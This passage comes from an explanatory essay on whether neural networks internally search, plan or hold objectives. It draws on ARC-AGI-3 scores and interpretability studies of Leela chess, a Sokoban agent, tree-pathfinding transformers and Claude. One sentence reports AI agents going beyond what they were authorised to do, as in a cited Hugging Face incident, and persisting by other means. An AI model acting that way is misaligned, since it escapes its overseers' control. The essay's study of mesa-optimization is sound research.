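| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better using the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than using the Standard harness with maximum effort. Keeping earlier work evidently mattered more than the reasoning setting. However, the score of 96.7 per cent doesn't prove that Astra planned within single passes, because a model with this setting at "none" can still write out its reasoning in its visible replies.

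OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* accepts OpenAI's point that a test always measures the surrounding setup too, but adds that ARC Prize uses a common setup to compare models. Both points are fair, since the 62.7 per cent score was lowered by forgetting that might not affect Astra in ordinary use, and the 99.9 per cent score was helped by a memory system that belongs to OpenAI's software as much as to the model.

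Neither harness samples many attempts and picks the best, so software of that kind doesn't explain the scores. But Astra got its best results with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read, so there is less evidence of how Astra got them.

### What the games show about planning

Astra's small number of actions is more informative than its score. At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. A player who searched by trying things out in the game would need far more actions. In Wentworth's terms, Astra can't have done most of its searching in the territory, so it either searched a map or had a good rule for choosing its moves. However, the comparison is with ordinary people rather than the best possible play, so it doesn't measure regret.

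Astra's notes are some direct evidence of a map. They record where objects are, which control does what, and the order of the next few moves, in a shorthand that Astra made up for the game. ARC Prize also observed that once the strongest models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. This suggests failures came more often from misunderstanding the rules than from planning badly after understanding them. However, a note that contains one plan doesn't show whether Astra considered any others.

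In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run programs. It built planners and search algorithms for individual games, and these programs clearly searched. In one maze-like game with guards, it started with a program that solved mazes, added the rules of combat and then the movements of the patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. This doesn't settle whether the network itself searched, because writing a maze solver is a familiar programming exercise. But anyone worried about what Astra might do with such programs would have to treat it like a system that searches.

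### Knowing what a model has not seen

The researchers who trained agents on mazes and small transformers on regression knew exactly what the training data contained. Nobody outside the companies that train commercial language models knows this for those models, and the companies may not know either, because there is so much text. This makes it hard to say that any problem is off-distribution.

ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for its official scores, so a model cannot memorise their solutions. But it has published other games of the same kind, and people and models had played over a million rounds of ARC-AGI-3 within a few months. A developer could train a model on those games or on thousands of imitations. The rise from 0.50 to 100 per cent in eight months could come from a better general ability to learn new games, practice at this type of game, or both. The scores of Inkling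 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, on the November leaderboard hint that such abilities can be narrow. It scored 81.7 per cent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, though the harness may partly explain the low second score.

An experiment by Agno, a software company, suggests that prior knowledge can matter a lot. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on the public games when it started from nothing and 96.42 when it first received notes from a stronger model that had played them. The small model's weights didn't change. These are the vendor's own figures, but a large effect is plausible. An observer who didn't know about the notes would have thought the model was excellent at unfamiliar games, and the same mistake is possible when training data contains the equivalent of notes.

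Events outside the laboratory are even harder to interpret. AI agents sometimes go beyond what they were authorised to do, as in the Hugging Face incident that led to a new test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). When they keep trying different means, this suggests functional search, but such incidents are not controlled tests.

Experimenters can learn more by changing one rule of a familiar problem than by trying to find a problem unlike anything in the training data. Suppose that, after a model's release, they build two games that look the same. Picking up a key opens the doors of that colour in the first game, as in many existing games, but locks them in the second. In the second game, the model sees one door become locked this way before it reaches the main maze. The experimenters then record only its first route, as psychologists record an animal's first choices after a change. A model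 that relies on what keys usually do will collect them and shut itself in, while one that uses the new rule will avoid any key that would block its way. Training might have included a game with locking keys, but the experimenters can repeat the test with dozens of reversed rules, and the more they use, the less likely it is that the model has practised them all.

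## Evidence from inside the networks

A model that passes the test with the locking keys has used a rule it had probably never practised, but we can't tell from the route it took whether it considered others. Researchers with access to a network's weights and internal activity can look for those other routes directly.

### What would count as finding search

To show that a network in a maze runs a literal search, an investigator would have to find at least two candidate routes in its internal activity, something that scores them, and a step that picks a route by its score. The investigator can then test each part by changing it. If route A scores higher than route B, lowering A's score below B's should make the network take B. Adding a wall to the network's internal copy of route A should have the same effect. If the network takes A anyway, either the investigator has misidentified the score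 or the network doesn't use that score to pick a route.

Most studies have found only some of this. One possible finding is *look-ahead*, the use of predicted future states to choose the present action. A chess player who works out a single line of play looks ahead without comparing that line with any other. Another is a stored plan, a series of future actions that the system holds in advance. The commuter has such a plan but has not compared it with alternatives for years. A third is a represented objective, which would be a standard inside the network that an investigator could alter so that the network pursued something else just as skilfully.

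### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Researchers trained probes on AlphaZero to predict chess concepts such as king safety. NicholasKees and janus object that such a probe may have picked up something that usually accompanies king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. They see no obvious way to tell the difference.

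Even if the network does contain the information, it may not use it. When the commuter reaches the church, he knows that the bridge comes next, so a mind-reader could detect "bridge" in his thoughts. But he turns left because he sees the church, and would do so even if he had forgotten the bridge.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change its internal activity and watch its output. One common method, *activation patching*, is to run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. Changing one feature in isolation is difficult because the features inside a network depend on one another. NicholasKees and janus ask how anyone could make a chess network treat the king as safe without changing much else about how it represents the position, or make a network trained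 on addition treat 2 + 2 as 5 without ruining its arithmetic.

They also warn that experiments often test a narrower claim than the one researchers care about. The claim may be that a network proposes candidate moves, while the experiment tests whether it proposes them in a form that a simple probe can read. A network that fails this test may still propose candidates in another form. They expect compact representations to be especially hard to recognise, because compression removes the regularities that distinguish a representation from noise. Failing to find search is therefore weak evidence that there is none, unless the investigator has learned what the network does instead.

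### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a trained network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. On its own, the network picks each move in a single pass through 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Every layer keeps a separate representation of each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the network's activity one square at a time.

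The study used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a smaller, weaker version fails, because these seemed most likely to require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Simple rules of thumb should mostly miss such a change. They then copied Leela's activity on one square from the altered position into its run on the original position. In layer 10, doing this to the square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart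 from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect on average, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

The researchers also found that an attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control such links, and the researchers set only the one for this link to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

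Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. A "rook head", for instance, links squares that a rook could move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers cut the links from its destination in all the rook heads, except the link back to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knights and bishops. In 60 per cent of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this also reduced the correct move's probability, for example from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Leela apparently computes what the piece would do after it arrived.

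Finally, a probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The interventions are better evidence than the probe because they show that Leela's first move depends on information about a later one, which is look-ahead, at least in difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Their selection also favoured puzzles in which the opponent replies by moving to the square of the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These made up 83 per cent of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

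### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used probes to look for information about the fifth and seventh moves. These papers count both players' moves, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they were only somewhat more accurate than probes on an untrained network.

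The same head in layer 12 also carries information back from these later moves, mainly when the opponent captures a piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. The head responds to this pattern wherever it occurs in the sequence. Some other patterns depend on different heads, and for others no head stands out. Checkmates depend on different heads from other winning lines. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to consist of several specialised mechanisms, each of which works in many positions.

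Cruz also tested whether Leela compares alternative moves, using 609 puzzles in which it gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves, A and B. Disrupting the network's activity on the square of the third move in the line starting with B often made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa. The choice between A and B therefore depends partly on what each leads to, as it would in a search.

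Some of this effect is automatic because the probabilities of all the moves add up to 100 per cent, so making B less attractive must make other moves more likely. Even a network that used only rules of thumb would score every legal move and favour the one with the highest score. The effect is informative because B's score depends on a move the player would make later. Leela seems to evaluate at least two continuations, though not very deeply, and to favour the better one.

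Cruz says the results cannot show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned to recognise "sacrifice here, checkmate there" as a single pattern would also respond to changes on both squares.

### A plan in a grid of arrows

The Sokoban network introduced by Guez and colleagues is smaller and better understood. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes to predict, for each square of a level, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that the agent would never do so. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square, but predicted far better than probes given the puzzle itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly form connected routes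 from boxes to targets.

To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers changed its internal activity to represent different ones. They prepared 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the activity that represents "never" along the short route, and the activity that represents the appropriate direction at the start of the long route.

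| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path | 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| The same, with random changes of similar size | 34 per cent | 30 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56 per cent | 73 per cent | 81 per cent |
| The same, with random changes of similar size | 32 per cent | 31 per cent | 4 per cent |

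The arrows are therefore a stored plan that influences what the agent does. They also become more accurate when the agent has to wait before moving, which fits the earlier finding that waiting helps it solve levels.

This paper has less evidence that the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the plan first sends a box down a corridor where it would block the agent's way to the other boxes, but after a few more rounds of computation, the plan sends the box along a longer route. In another, the plan sends two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them. The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see. The network may have improved the plans by evaluating them, but the pictures don't show what caused the changes.

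### How the network extends and abandons a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced these changes to the network's weights. In 2024, Taufeeque and other colleagues had found a plan in the same network but no procedure for scoring rival plans. The 2025 paper found a way that rival paths compete.

The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number generally means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Some grids hold near-term moves and others hold later ones, so the plan can send two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other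 37 grids reduced it by 11 per cent, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41 per cent.

The plan starts next to the boxes and the targets. One set of weights extends it forwards from a box, and another extends it backwards from a target. In an idealised straight corridor, it grows like this:

```
round 1    box  →  ·  ·  ·  ·  →  target
round 2    box  →  →  ·  ·  →  →  target
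round 3    box  →  →  →  →  →  →  target
```

The weights that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so paths tend to turn only where they can't go straight. These weights are part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up when the agent pushes it.

At a wall, the network puts a negative number in the grid. The weights that extend a path also carry this number back along it, which erases the last few steps. In one level, the half of the plan that started at the target went up from a junction, turned right and hit a wall. The negative number travelled back to the junction and weakened the upward path there. A path in another direction then replaced it and connected with the half that started at the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the bad path remained and the network's plan pushed the box through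 the wall.

When two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both started with similar strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both paths remained. Here the network represents two candidates and selects one, and intervening on that selection has the predicted effect. The researchers found the same kinds of mechanism in four networks they trained separately.

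Their work also shows how a probe can mislead. They tried to change the agent's action by altering either the path channels or the activity that earlier probes had identified. For the agent's own movements, this worked in 53 per cent of cases with the channels and 21 per cent with the probes. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the probes also relying on grids that merely correlate with the plan.

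### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They list four parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a way of deciding what to explore next, and a value that determines the final choice. They identify something in the network that corresponds to each. In their view, the strength of a path acts as its value, since targets add positive numbers, obstacles add negative ones, and the network selects the stronger path.

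The evidence that the network represents an objective is weaker than the evidence that it searches. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions earned more reward, but the numbers in the path channels do not measure length. The network builds each path from both ends, and it usually chooses the shorter path because that path's two halves meet first. The researchers used this timing to make the agent choose the longer of two paths, which shows that the network doesn't score complete paths by their length.

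The network does seem to represent the targets as places where boxes should go. Researchers could test this part of the objective directly by changing the weights that respond to targets so that they respond to another object. If the agent then planned just as well for pushing boxes onto that object, the researchers would have found an objective they could replace, as Flint's idea of retargetability requires. The 2019 definition requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective, and so far the evidence for a search in this network is much better than the evidence for an explicitly represented objective.

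Other researchers have used AI agents to partly reproduce the Sokoban findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban network to a team of six agents, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked them whether the network forms internal plans. Du and Chung divided the findings of *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* into 11 parts and withheld them from the agents. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 parts, or 76 per cent. They did best at using probes to find plans represented in the network, and worse at showing how it builds plans or at changing its behaviour through interventions. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

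This adds some support for the stored plan but no new mechanism. It is not fully independent, because Chung co-wrote the original paper and because that paper, published in 2025, could have been in the models' training data. Memory alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, since other research software using some of the same models recovered at most 19 per cent of the findings.

### Backward chains and prepared rhymes

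A network can find a route without comparing alternatives. Jenner and colleagues mention a small transformer that Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths in trees, and whose method Brinkmann's team could interpret. It works backwards from the goal. Each point in a tree has only one link leading into it, so stepping back repeatedly from the goal must eventually lead to the start. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and the goal is E. One step back from E is B, and one more is A, which gives the path A, B, E without considering C or D.

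The network computes and stores this chain of future steps for the tree it is given. In Millidge's terms this is direct optimization, but the network does not compare alternatives, because only one link leads to each point in a tree and working backwards therefore involves no choice. In a graph where several links lead to the same point, the same method would need some way to choose between them.

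Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude found something similar in language. When Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", which did not rhyme.

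These interventions show that Claude had planned the end of the line and chose the earlier words to suit it. They also show that other endings were possible, but they do not show that Claude scored "rabbit" and "habit" and picked the better one. The last word may instead have been the strongest association that fitted the rhyme and the subject. Replacing one word with another also does not test whether Claude had an objective such as "make it rhyme" or only a habit of preparing rhyming words.

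### Sums from rules of thumb

Networks do not always learn an algorithm for tasks that people solve with one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with collections of heuristics instead of a general procedure.

Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 illustrates how this can work. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, and another computes its last digit. If the estimate is "between 90 and 99" and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. Neither pathway produces the full answer alone, and nothing carries a digit from one column to the next. A network with enough rules of this sort could get most sums right without using anything like the method taught in schools.

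No step in this process generates 95 as a candidate, checks it and compares it with 94. One could describe combining the rules as narrowing a range of candidates, which is close to the search over constraints that NicholasKees and janus describe, but if this counted as search, so would almost any classifier that combines several clues. The example is useful because the investigators found the rules that produce the answers, rather than only looking for an algorithm and failing to find one.

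The cases differ in what the researchers have found:

| Case | Look-ahead | Stored plan | Comparison of alternatives | Represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, without tree search | Yes | Parts of the best line | Some evidence, for two lines | Not shown |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | Yes, between rival paths | Partly: targets but not path length |
| Paths in trees | Yes | Yes | No | Goal given in each problem |
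| Claude's rhymes | Yes | The last word of the line | Not shown | Not shown |
| Arithmetic | No | No | No | No |

### What internal evidence adds to behaviour

The network failed on zig-zag Sokoban levels of 16 by 16 squares or larger. Its behaviour left open whether its method could not follow such long paths or a signal faded along the way, but an intervention settled the question. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.2 the weights that extend the plan, the same network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. The method was evidently suitable for longer paths, but the signal was too weak to maintain them.

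Researchers could not have learned this from any score on the original network. Someone who saw only its failures might have concluded that it had memorised paths of a certain length. Changing the weights also makes the explanation more convincing, because researchers with a wrong account of how the network extends its plans would probably not have known which weights to strengthen.

There is some direct evidence that the network's planning still works in unfamiliar levels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives examples in which the network plans successfully with extra boxes and targets. In other examples, a wall appears across a planned route or disappears to open a better one, and the plan changes accordingly. Walls were fixed in every training level, so a plan merely recalled at the start would not have adapted. These are individual examples, so they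 don't show how often the plans fail.

### A solution that the network does not play

A mechanism can also keep working on unfamiliar inputs without determining the network's output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined the moves Leela would have made if it had stopped at each layer. In some puzzles, it would have played the winning move at an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues.

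The winning move might have ranked first in an earlier layer by chance, since there are 15 layers in which this could happen. The researchers therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead, with similar results. A probe for the third move was up to 79 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solves. Cutting the link in layer 12 also still had an effect. In one puzzle, it lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, although Leela would not have played that move even with the link intact.

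In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent Leela plays a quiet move instead. The researchers found that the last layers increasingly favour safe positions, and suspected that this preference overrides the solution. To test this, they changed the activity in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

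On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. But the changed network also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover answers the network had already found. The recovery of forgotten puzzles is therefore weaker evidence of an override than it first appears, and may partly occur because bold moves are often correct in puzzles.

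The researchers also checked whether training had taught Leela to prefer the wrong moves. Leela learns to imitate the choices of a tree search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93 per cent of its visits went to the winning move. These positions had most likely never occurred in training, but if they had, training would have rewarded the sacrifice. A preference for safety that suited ordinary games had carried over to positions where it was wrong.

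Besides choosing moves, Leela estimates who will win from a given position, and here its estimates conflict with its choices. When the researchers gave it the positions after the winning move and after the move it had chosen, it rated the position after the winning move as better in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward were highest just before a wall that it ran straight through. Finding an evaluation in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it to choose actions.

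Anyone who predicted Leela's moves from the look-ahead found in the puzzles it solves would have been wrong about all the forgotten puzzles. The researchers therefore warn that identifying an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict its behaviour. Interventions on familiar inputs, like behavioural tests on them, do not show which mechanism will determine the network's output when conditions change.

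Experimenters can repeat the interventions on inputs that differ from training in a known way. In Sokoban, they could block a planned route with a type of obstacle the network had never encountered, then erase the path channels in half of the trials. If the agent got round the obstacle equally often with and without the channels, something other than the stored plan would be guiding it. If the agent failed even though the channels contained a workable route, the experimenters could strengthen that route in the channels to test whether another part of the network was overriding it.
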